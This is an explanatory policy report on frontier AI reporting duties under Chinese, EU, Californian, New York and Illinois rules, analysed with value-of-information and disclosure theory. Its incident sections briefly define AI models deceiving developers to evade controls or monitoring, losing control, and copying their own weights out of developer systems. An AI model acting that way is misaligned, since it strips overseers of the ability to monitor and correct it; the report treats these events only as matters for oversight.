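# Do frontier AI reporting and registration duties give governments information they can use?

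## What AI developers must report, and to whom

Frontier AI reporting duties require the companies that build the most capable AI models to give information about those models to a government, the public, or both. China introduced the first such duties in 2022, and a United States executive order followed in 2023. The European Union's duties took effect in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The information can include anything from an office address to an account of a model that deceived its own developers, and officials keep much of it confidential.

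### Frontier models and training compute

A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI model that a developer trains on a very broad body of data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) instead defined them by danger, as highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to threaten public safety, such as designing new biochemical weapons or evading human control. Both definitions are sensible, but they don't much help a company lawyer who has to work out, before training starts, whether a law applies.

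So legislators in the United States and Europe settled on training compute, which a developer can calculate in advance. To train a model, computers repeatedly adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's output improves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, the figure in the American rules. Twenty thousand such chips running at full speed would need about two months.

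California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the template for the other state laws. *California SB 53* (2025), the text archived by AGORA, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers count the operations themselves, and the total is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. A company that trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties. Only a few companies and models may meet these tests so far, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), though the number could rise fast before 2030.

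### Why a government knows less than the developer

A developer sees its training data, its test results and its own staff's use of a model, often well before release, while an official sees what the company publishes. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) wrote in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that policymakers' knowledge of generative models depended entirely on what companies chose to disclose, and that even the companies could only guess at what their rivals had. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, supports their account. It grades major developers on disclosure, and the average score was 31% for disclosure of measures against risk and 15% for disclosure of a model's effects after release.

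A reporting duty can close only part of this gap. Bommasani and colleagues also argue that developers on their own do not fully understand the technology or its harms. If so, even a candid report will omit anything the developer did not think to test.

### Five kinds of duty

The duties differ mainly in who receives the information and when.

Filing means entering an algorithm, a model or a company in a government register, usually around the time a service starts. China relies on this method. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes algorithm registration there, alongside security assessments for models that could mobilise public opinion. New York and Illinois will keep registers of companies. In both states, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with its business names, addresses, main owners and three contacts for officials to call. Neither state's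 law requires the statement to cover the model itself, although both states' agencies may ask for more.

A notification is a message that a model has crossed a legal threshold or will cross it. The EU AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify after its model meets the threshold or after the developer learns that it will. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, covered even companies that only intended to train a qualifying model. Notifications are useful because they can arrive during training, when an authority can ask questions even though there is no finished model to test.

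Developers either keep documentation until an authority asks for it or send it on a schedule. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. California's large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Illinois will require an annual outside audit from 2028, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out as the step beyond California and New York. The auditor gets access to unredacted material, and the state receives a redacted copy of the audit report. California's legislators wrote outside evaluation into SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

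Developers must publish transparency reports on their websites no later than the model's release. Under SB 53, the basic report needs to include only the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, and the developer's website and contact details. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and explain any material change to it within 30 days. They may redact trade secrets and security details. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standard for any of these disclosures. Each developer explains in its own terms whether and how it manages the risk, which makes reports from different developers hard to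 compare.

Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, and the American trigger is narrower than the name suggests. SB 53 reserves "catastrophic risk" for a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons assistance, unsupervised serious crime or cyberattack, or escape from control. A "critical safety incident" is then one of four things:

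- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

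A theft of model weights that injures nobody does not by itself trigger the reporting duty. Neither does a loss of control that injures nobody, unless deception brings it under the last item. The report need contain only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. European law covers a wider range of harms, which CSIS says include infrastructure disruption, rights violations and environmental harm.

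### The regimes compared

The state entries below are based on the enacted versions of California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). California's maximum penalty comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The other entries are based on Executive Order 14110, China's 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms and 2023 measures on generative AI, and the EU AI Act.

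| Regime | Threshold | Recipient | Deadline | What is public | Penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal, Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Department of Commerce | Ongoing reports, starting within 90 days of the order | No publication duty | None set in the order | 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025 |
| China | Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise society; no compute threshold | Cyberspace Administration of China | 10 working days after the service starts | Lists of filed algorithms and services | Warning, then fines of up to 100,000 yuan under the 2022 provisions | 1 March 2022; generative AI measures from 15 August 2023 |
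| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can designate others | AI Office of the European Commission | Notification within two weeks; serious incidents without undue delay | List of systemic-risk models; summary of training content | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Office of Emergency Services | Incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; internal-use summaries every three months | Frameworks and transparency reports | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
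| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents in 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger; summaries every three months | As California, plus a list of developers that have filed | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not filing | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incidents also to the Attorney General | Same as New York | As New York, plus redacted audit reports | Same as New York, and also for a missing audit | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

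The 24-hour reports go to whichever police or public safety authority fits the incident, and not necessarily to the agency in the table.

New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, which would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law. An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 replaced that version and moved the start to 1 January 2027 (see the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect on the same day, but its framework and audit requirements begin a year later. The state's first annual report on incidents is due in January 2029.

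At the start of December 2026, California's was the only one of the three state laws in force. China's and the EU's duties were also in force. The federal order had ended nearly two years earlier, and Congress had not replaced it. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the November midterms could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

### What supporters promised

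Hadfield and colleagues called for a national registry in July 2023, before any of the American rules, and proposed more than most of those rules later included. Developers of models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, would have to tell a secure government office about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, which the office would keep confidential. It would be illegal for developers or customers to use an unregistered model, and a developer could lose its registration for a deceptive filing. Hadfield and colleagues wanted no further restrictions at that stage. They expected the registry to help officials enforce existing law, especially export controls, and to build a core of public expertise that could inform later rules. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a fuller proposal written in collaboration with Cuéllar and O'Reilly, kept the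 central idea of one national database of frontier models.

They also hoped that registration would separate scrupulous developers from the rest, since those who didn't register would attract scrutiny. This is the weakest part of the case, because officials can't notice that a developer is missing from the register unless they already know it is training a model. The proposal has a partial answer, which is that customers and service providers could demand proof of registration, but that does little about a model that a developer keeps for itself instead of selling.

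Early warning is the benefit that lawmakers promised most plainly. The opening findings of SB 53 describe prompt incident reports as a way for government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. New York's legislators reused the sentence but kept only "monitor effectively". A preamble can't support strong conclusions, but New York's version promises less, and monitoring requires quite different staff from responding.

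Other supporters put more weight on gathering evidence for later laws. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an evidence dilemma in which legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait, and presents SB 53 as a way to ease it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank generally skeptical of regulation, likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Bommasani and colleagues add that through incident reporting, regulators can learn of harms nobody thought to list in advance. They also expect it to cost the agency fairly little, since the agency mostly waits for reports to come in. The savings are only in collecting the reports, because someone still has to read them.

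To hold developers accountable, the law forbids them to break the safety rules they write and publish, or to mislead people about those rules. In New York, for example, the Attorney General will be able to seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. This is a weak check on a developer with vague rules, because few actions would violate them.

Bommasani and colleagues wrote that transparency is often insufficient without separate verification, and they took seriously the charge of "transparency washing", meaning disclosure that takes the place of real change. Part of their remedy was a concrete plan for how officials will analyse what developers disclose and base decisions on it. That standard is demanding, because even an accurate report is worth little to an authority if it could never change what the authority does.

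Each regime can be judged by what the authority received, whether its staff could use it, and whether any report changed a decision. Secrecy makes all three hard for outsiders to determine. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law, and New York and Illinois will do the same. If no reports are public, developers may have filed none, or the agency may have received reports that outsiders haven't seen.

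## What decision theory says a report is worth

Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to price a report before anyone reads it. The decision analyst Ronald Howard set out the method in *Information Value Theory* (1966). An authority has to pick one of several actions, and the loss from each depends on facts the authority doesn't have. Without a report, it picks the action with the lowest expected loss, which is the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. With a report, it can pick a different action for each result the report might contain. The improvement is the value of information:

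*value of a report = expected loss of the best action without the report − expected loss when the action may depend on the report*

Even an accurate report has zero value for a decision if the authority would take the same action whatever it read. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from public health. A government will adopt a policy to cut traffic pollution only if it expects the policy to prevent more than 500 strokes a year. The current estimate is 375, with a plausible range of about 120 to 800. If research improved the estimate by lowering it to 200, the government would still reject the policy. For this decision, only research that could push the estimate past 500 is worth paying for.

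### A regulator with two options

Suppose a regulator can either allow or delay the release of a new AI model. Delay causes a loss of 20, in arbitrary units, whether or not the model is dangerous. Allowing a safe model causes no loss, and allowing a dangerous one causes a loss of 200. Five percent of models are dangerous. These numbers are invented to illustrate what makes a report valuable and what can remove that value.

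With no report, allowing a model has an expected loss of 10 (5% of 200) and delaying it has a loss of 20, so the regulator allows every model. It would delay only if the chance of danger rose above 10%, where both options have an expected loss of 20.

Perfect information would let the regulator delay only the dangerous models. The expected loss would then be 5% of 20, or 1, so perfect information is worth 9, which is the most any report can be worth for this decision.

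A more realistic report flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the report flags 40 of those plus 95 safe ones. A flagged model has a 40 in 135 chance, or about 30%, of being dangerous, and the regulator delays it. The total loss is 2,700 from delaying 135 models plus 2,000 from the 10 dangerous models the report misses. The average loss per model is 4.7, compared with 10 without the report, so the report is worth 5.3 per model.

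Now suppose developers slant their results, so that the report flags only 10 of the 50 dangerous models but still flags the same 95 safe ones. A flagged model then has about a 9.5% chance of being dangerous, nearly double the original 5%. But that is still below 10%, so the regulator allows the flagged models too, and the report is worth nothing.

A compute threshold can fail for the opposite reason. If it catches all 50 dangerous models but also 855 of the 950 safe ones, a model above the threshold has only a 5.5% chance of being dangerous, so the regulator allows it. Delaying every model above the threshold would give an expected loss of 18.1 per model, which is worse than having no report.

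| Report | Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Response to a flag | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 100% | 0% | 100% | Delay | 9 |
| Useful report | 80% | 10% | 29.6% | Delay | 5.3 |
| Useful report, half of them read | 80% | 10% | 29.6% | Delay, if staff read it | 2.65 |
| Shaded report | 20% | 10% | 9.5% | Allow | 0 |
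| Compute threshold | 100% | 90% | 5.5% | Allow | 0 |

The half-read row assumes that staff pick reports to read at random and that the regulator allows any model whose report they don't read. The value of reporting then falls in proportion to the share of reports left unread. Shading has a more abrupt effect, because a report can lose some accuracy and still be useful, but it becomes worthless once a flag no longer justifies a delay.

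One formula covers every row except the half-read one. If a report flags a share *h* of dangerous models and a share *f* of safe ones, its value is 9*h* − 19*f*, or zero if that is negative. The 9 comes from the 5% of models that are dangerous, where each correct flag saves 180 (the 200 avoided, less 20 for the delay). The 19 comes from the 95% that are safe, where each false flag wastes 20. A report therefore has value only if it flags dangerous models at more than about 2.1 times the rate of safe ones. The ratio is 2 for the shaded report and 1.1 for the compute threshold, so both are worth zero.

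A report's value depends as much on the regulator's options as on the report's accuracy. Every row of the table is worth zero to a regulator with no power to delay a release. With an extra option, even the shaded report can be worth something. Suppose the regulator can inspect a model for 12, learn the truth, and then decide. Inspecting every model isn't worthwhile, because perfect information is worth only 9 on average. But it is worth about 17 for a model that the shaded report has flagged, so the regulator inspects those models, which raises the value of the shaded report to about 0.5. This is an argument for letting agencies demand further documents after a weak warning.

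Political opposition also limits a regulator's options. Magesan and Turner (2008), in *The Value of Information in Public Decisions*, modelled an environmental regulator opposed by polluting firms, and compared the value of learning the social cost of the pollution with the value of learning how profitable the firms are. Learning about the firms is more valuable when even small extra losses to them greatly affect the regulator's ability to carry out a policy. By analogy, an AI regulator that expects opposition to any delay may need to know how much the delay would cost the developer, but none of the frontier AI laws requires developers to report this.

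Reports cost money to write and read. Masinter (2020), in *The National Environmental Policy Act*, proposed using the value of information to limit how much analysis American law should require of federal agencies. More information may improve a decision, but at some point the expected improvement is worth less than the information costs. The same limit makes sense for AI reporting. In the example, a reporting duty that costs more than 5.3 per model isn't worth having for this decision alone.

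### When one report beats another

All of these values depend on the regulator's losses, and another authority could have different ones. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asked when one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every decision. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, explains that this holds exactly when someone with the better source could imitate the other by adding random noise, without knowing anything more about the facts. Economists call this garbling. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that when there are only two possibilities, such as dangerous and safe, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, here missed dangers and false alarms.

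The shaded report is a garbling of the useful one, meaning that anyone with the useful report could reproduce the shaded report's error rates by deleting most of the flags at random and adding a few elsewhere. So no authority, whatever its priorities, could do better with the shaded report than with the useful one.

The compute threshold isn't a garbling of the useful report, because it never misses a dangerous model, so some authority must do better with the threshold than with the report. The regulator is such an authority if the loss from allowing a dangerous model rises to 2,000. With no report, it delays every model, at a loss of 20 each. The useful report doesn't help, because 1.2% of the models it doesn't flag are still dangerous, so allowing one carries an expected loss of about 24. With the threshold, the regulator can clear 95 safe models in every 1,000, which reduces the average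 loss by 1.9 per model. A very cautious regulator can therefore use a threshold that is useless as an alarm to decide which models to leave alone. This result depends on the assumption that every dangerous model lies above the threshold.

### Whether developers will tell the truth

So far we have considered shading without a motive. A developer who wants a quick release has a motive to shade its report, but a well-known result in economics suggests that hiding bad news should backfire.

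Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist who sells boxes of up to 100 apples. The seller may leave the label blank but may not lie. A buyer who sees a blank label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. Every seller therefore discloses the full count, a result economists call unraveling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result and suggested that it could apply to a regulated firm and its regulator. If communication is free and the regulator can detect any withholding, the regulator should assume the worst about anything the firm leaves out, and the firm's best response is to disclose everything.

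Grossman asked what a disclosure law adds to a law against lying, and under these assumptions it adds nothing. A reporting duty for AI developers can therefore be useful only if some of the assumptions fail, and several of them do for frontier AI.

The most important condition is that everyone must know the developer has the information. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits this point to the economist Ronald Dye. If a sender may be uninformed, silence could mean either that it has bad news or that it has no information. Outsiders can't distinguish a developer that never tested a model for help with biological weapons from one that ran the test, disliked the result and said nothing. Requiring developers to report whatever they find doesn't fix this, and could even reward them for not testing. California's internal-use summaries carry some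 of this risk, since they cover whatever assessments the developer has made. A published safety framework counters this risk only if it commits the developer to specific tests.

Disclosure also has drawbacks, such as revealing a trade secret or a security detail that helps attackers. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that these drawbacks stop unravelling only if they outweigh what the sender would gain by disclosing.

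*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that unravelling also breaks down when information is only partly verifiable, because some senders then have no message that would set them apart. Anyone can check the apple label by counting the apples. Grossman contrasted this with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because nobody knows what "best" means. A developer's claim that it has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level is much closer to the doctor's claim than to the apple label.

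Unravelling can also fail because a regulator has few options. Each extra apple raises the price a little, so a seller has a reason to reveal it. But *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) points out that policymakers often choose among a handful of actions, which can let a sender withhold information successfully. If every developer stays silent, the chance of danger remains at 5% and the two-option regulator allows every release. Even the safest developer then gains nothing by proving its model safe, so they all stay silent. A regulator could change this by credibly promising to delay every undocumented model, and a legal duty backed by penalties is one way to make such a promise.

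If developers could say anything, with no check and no penalty, their reports would be what Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled in 1982 as cheap talk. In their model, the sender sees a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver to act as if it were slightly higher. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark for the honesty of language models, calculates how many distinct messages the sender can credibly use. The maximum is seven when the two sides' preferred actions differ by 0.01, four when they differ by 0.04, and two when they differ by 0.12. In the last case, the messages amount to "below 0.26" and "above 0.26". So a developer that wants a little less caution than the regulator could still convey a rough grade of risk, but the regulator would have no reason to believe a precise figure. Frontier AI laws forbid misleading statements, so reports under them aren't pure cheap talk,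 but the model fits any claim too vague for anyone to prove false.

Incident reports raise a different problem because a developer may be reporting its own violation. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that an enforcer can induce violators to confess by charging them no more than the penalty they would expect if they kept quiet. Deterrence stays the same, and the enforcer saves the cost of investigating people who have already confessed. If California had a 10% chance of discovering a concealed incident, its $1 million maximum penalty would make the expected penalty for hiding one at most $100,000. A developer that cared only about money would report only if reporting cost it less than that in legal exposure, staff time and lost customers. Reporting could easily cost more for a company with over $500 million in revenue. Confidentiality lowers the cost of reporting, but it also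 keeps the public from learning what was reported.

Another way to make reporting less damaging to a company is to reduce the penalties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours that reduce or waive penalties for companies that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and fix it. Serious or bad-faith cases are excepted, which matters because leniency could otherwise protect reckless conduct. Aviation has somewhat similar protections. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites a European regulation that combines mandatory and voluntary reporting of aviation incidents with non-punitive treatment and the removal of identifying details. Bommasani and colleagues mention the immunity provisions of the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States.

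### Duties that work without a regulator's decision

The main objection to this approach is that a reporting duty might be valuable even if no regulator ever changes a decision because of a report. It might make developers more careful, inform the public or supply evidence for later laws.

The argument about conduct is the strongest of these. A developer that has to describe a dangerous test result may fix the problem first. In the worked example, if the duty cut the share of dangerous models from 5% to 4%, the expected loss would fall from 10 to 8 even if no one at the agency read the reports. That gain of 2, minus what the extra care costs developers, is more than the shaded report or the compute threshold was worth to the original regulator.

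But developers have less reason to be careful if they know that nobody reads the reports. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models a company that chooses how much effort to put into reducing harm. A reporting duty adds an expected penalty that depends on how heavy enforcement is and on the probability that an incident reaches the regulator in a form it can act on. If both are above zero, the company's effort rises, unless it is already doing all it can. Effort hardly changes if the duty is narrow, if companies under-report, or if the agency rarely follows up. So in this model, the conduct argument doesn't justify a reporting duty when the agency can't use the reports. Public documents are a partial exception, because customers, journalists and employees can also embarrass a developer.

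Researchers could look for a change in conduct by comparing the same developer before and after a duty took effect, or developers just above a reporting threshold with similar ones just below it. Extra tests, postponed releases and new safeguards would all count as changes. The statistical evidence will be weak because there are so few frontier developers, and other pressures on them change at the same time. Internal records or testimony linking a particular safeguard to the duty would be more convincing.

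The same theory applies to informing the public, but with different decision-makers. A published report is worth something to a hospital choosing a model, an insurer setting a premium or a researcher deciding what to test if it could change what they do. Evidence of this value would be a contract, a premium or a research finding that someone can trace to a mandated document. Confidential filings can't inform these decisions unless the agency publishes something drawn from them.

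The theory also applies when reported information is used as evidence for later laws, except that legislators make the decision, and they make it later. Signs of this use would be a bill, committee analysis or impact assessment that cites the information, and a provision that depends on it. A citation in a preamble is weak evidence, since legislators can easily add one to a bill they had already settled on.

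The objection does expose a limit of the worked example, which lists every possible danger in advance. It is hard to assign a probability to the unforeseen harms that Bommasani and colleagues say incident reports can reveal, so the formula will tend to undervalue those reports. The narrower question still applies to the regimes, though. California's lawmakers promised a response to incidents, which requires some official to act.

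### A test for a changed decision

A report changed a decision if three things are true:

- **It came first.** The authority had the report before it chose.
- **It was used.** The people who made the choice relied on the report, as a decision document, official testimony or a similar record shows.
- **Without it, the choice would have differed.** The authority would have acted differently, or at a materially different time.

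The last condition includes timing because the promised benefit is early warning, and issuing an order a month sooner can amount to a different decision.

The last condition is the hardest to establish. Suppose a developer reports an incident on Monday, a newspaper publishes the story on Tuesday, and the authority opens an inquiry on Friday that cites the report. The report came first and officials used it, but if they would have opened the same inquiry on the same day because of the newspaper story, the report didn't change the decision. Good evidence of what they would have done without the report would be an earlier draft, a standing policy or the treatment of a similar case without a report. This would be even easier to establish if authorities wrote down their plans before receiving a report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) similarly recommends that AI evaluation reports explain which decisions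 the results inform and which outcomes would trigger specific actions.

Failing this test doesn't by itself make a report worthless, because even a good report will usually fail it. The useful report in the example flags only 13.5% of models, and the regulator treats the rest as it would have without the report. There is a 23% chance that it flags none of ten independent models, in which case even an observer who could see every decision would find no change. With fifty models, that chance falls below one in a thousand. A record with no changed decisions is therefore weak evidence against a reporting duty if it covers few models, and much stronger evidence if it covers many.

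## Which reported facts could trigger a government decision

A report can change a decision only if the authority receiving it has a decision to make. The legal texts list both the facts developers must report and the actions officials may take. Matching the two shows which facts could affect a decision, but not whether any of them did. Officials may never use a power they hold, and they may act on facts that no law required anyone to report.

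### What each authority can do

The European Commission has the most options. Its AI Office alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the powers in a rough sequence: officials can demand documents and information under Article 91, test a model under Article 92, request mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall under Article 93, and fine a developer under Article 101. They can also fine a developer for ignoring an Article 93 request.

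The AI Office may test a model when documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may request mitigation of a systemic risk only if such a test has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so a worrying report isn't enough by itself. Oddly, Article 93 doesn't require a prior test for restricting or recalling a model, only that the measure be necessary and appropriate.

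The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, if the matter is urgent and the developer appears to have broken the Act. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The regulation lets testers request a model's weights, source code and any level of access that the developer's own staff have.

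California's officials can do much less. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports. That office or the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and the Attorney General can sue for penalties. SB 53 doesn't let officials test a model, order a safeguard or halt a release. Its list of recipients also leaves out private operators of critical systems, such as hospitals and power companies, so the office would have to warn them without sharing the report or go through another agency.

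From January 2027, New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In Illinois, only the Attorney General will be able to enforce the state's frontier AI law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). China's regulator can warn and fine companies, though their duty to file with it isn't tied to compute.

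The US federal government relies on developers to cooperate before release. Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that a June 2026 executive order asks developers for up to 30 days to assess a model. The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Export controls are a much stronger power. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government issued a directive blocking non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. No federal reporting duty was in force at the time, so officials can make a major decision about a model without one.

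Any government can also change which models it buys, and legislatures can amend the rules. Neither option depends on a reporting law. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

### Compute and computing clusters

A training compute figure can reach the AI Office before the model is finished, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no finding in the machine learning literature shows that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are particularly likely to pose catastrophic risks. Its best example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer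 operations than that. Such models improve when they use more computing power to answer a question, and a training compute figure doesn't include that power.

The definition of training compute is unsettled. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include computation used to generate synthetic training data or repeated after a training run fails. Two companies could answer differently in good faith and report different totals for identical models, even if neither made an error in its figures.

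A compute notification can therefore justify a request for information or heavier duties for the developer, but it can hardly justify a recall. The choice of threshold also determines how many models officials must consider. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that three models exceed 10^26 operations and around fifteen fall between 10^25 and 10^26. By those estimates, the EU threshold covers about six times as many models as the American one.

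Governments can learn the size of a computing cluster even before training starts. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, which at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. That duty ended with the order, and neither the EU rules nor the state laws replaced it. A large cluster might serve customers instead of training a new model, so its size could justify little more than asking the owner about its plans or checking compliance with export rules.

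### Test results and the developer's own thresholds

Much of the detail in European reporting comes from the Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. The report must contain all test results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each test. It must also compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers elicit its full capabilities.

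These test results predict harm better than compute does, because they measure dangerous abilities directly. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, since the testers may have failed to draw out an ability, which is one reason the Code requires a safety margin. The AI Office could respond to a high score by running its own test and then requesting mitigation. But a report that arrives on release day gives officials no time to intervene beforehand. Developers acting in good faith can even send the full report up to 15 business days late, if they first explain why they consider the risks acceptable.

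A developer may also cross a threshold it set for itself. For each of the main systemic risks, the Code requires signatories to define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template on the website of the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists the safeguards required at each tier. If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must take measures before proceeding, such as holding back, restricting or recalling the model.

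California also lets developers choose their own thresholds, but the Attorney General can seek a penalty if a developer ignores its published framework. A crossed threshold therefore gives the state a standard to enforce, which a raw test score doesn't. How well the threshold predicts harm depends on how sensibly the developer chose it.

### Safeguard failures, thefts and incidents

If users find a reliable way around a model's refusal to help with weapons, the developer's case for releasing the model may no longer hold. Signatories of the Code must then update their Model Report within a "reasonable" time. A safeguard failure matters little if the model can't do much harm, but combined with a high score on a test of weapons knowledge, it would be a strong reason for a government to test the model and request mitigation.

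No recall can get stolen model weights back, and the thief can remove the safeguards, so an early report is useful mainly for involving the police and warning likely targets. The Code allows five days for an initial report and covers both theft by people and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. California's SB 53 requires a report only if death or injury results, by which time a warning may be too late. But it protects employees who manage these risks if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger, even when the company has no duty to report it.

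The Code also gives developers two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death and fifteen to report other serious harms. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. They must also report any action they recommend the authorities take, a useful requirement that California's short form doesn't include. Incident reports come too late to prevent the first harm, but they are good evidence that a similar harm could happen again.

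*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. They rated safety incident reporting and security information sharing as the most effective, with 70–91% agreement across risk areas. The experts gave these opinions before the European and state duties took effect, so the survey is not evidence that the duties work.

### Use inside the company

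A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. California's Office of Emergency Services can learn of the risks from developers' internal-use summaries, but SB 53 gives it few ways to act on an alarming one. The law gives the office no power to stop the use, and its clause on passing reports to other authorities covers incident reports and employees' disclosures, not these summaries.

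The AI Office learns from the Model Report how a developer has used a model, but the report is due only when the model goes on the market. Article 93's powers to restrict, withdraw and recall also concern the market, so they are poorly suited to a model used only internally. This makes the early compute notification more useful than it first appears, because officials can use it to identify which developers to ask about internal use.

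No regime requires developers to report the share of AI research that AI does. The Code comes closest by calling for a description of how the developer has used the model to build, oversee or evaluate other models, and an outline of its development plans for the next six months. A percentage would be hard to define, though outsiders such as METR have begun to estimate how much AI speeds up research. A rising share could mean that reports go out of date faster, which could justify more frequent reporting and earlier tests, though it wouldn't show that a particular model is dangerous.

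The table lists these facts. "Signatories" are developers that have signed the Code, and they report to the AI Office. The California entries refer to SB 53.

| Reported fact | Who must report it | How early | How well it predicts harm | Decision it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU developers | Within two weeks, possibly during training | Poorly | Request information; apply heavier duties |
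| Cluster size | Nobody under the EU or state rules | Before training, under the former US order | Very poorly | Ask about training plans; check exports |
| Dangerous-capability results | Signatories; large California developers publish summaries | At release | Fairly well if testing is thorough | Test the model, then request mitigation or restriction |
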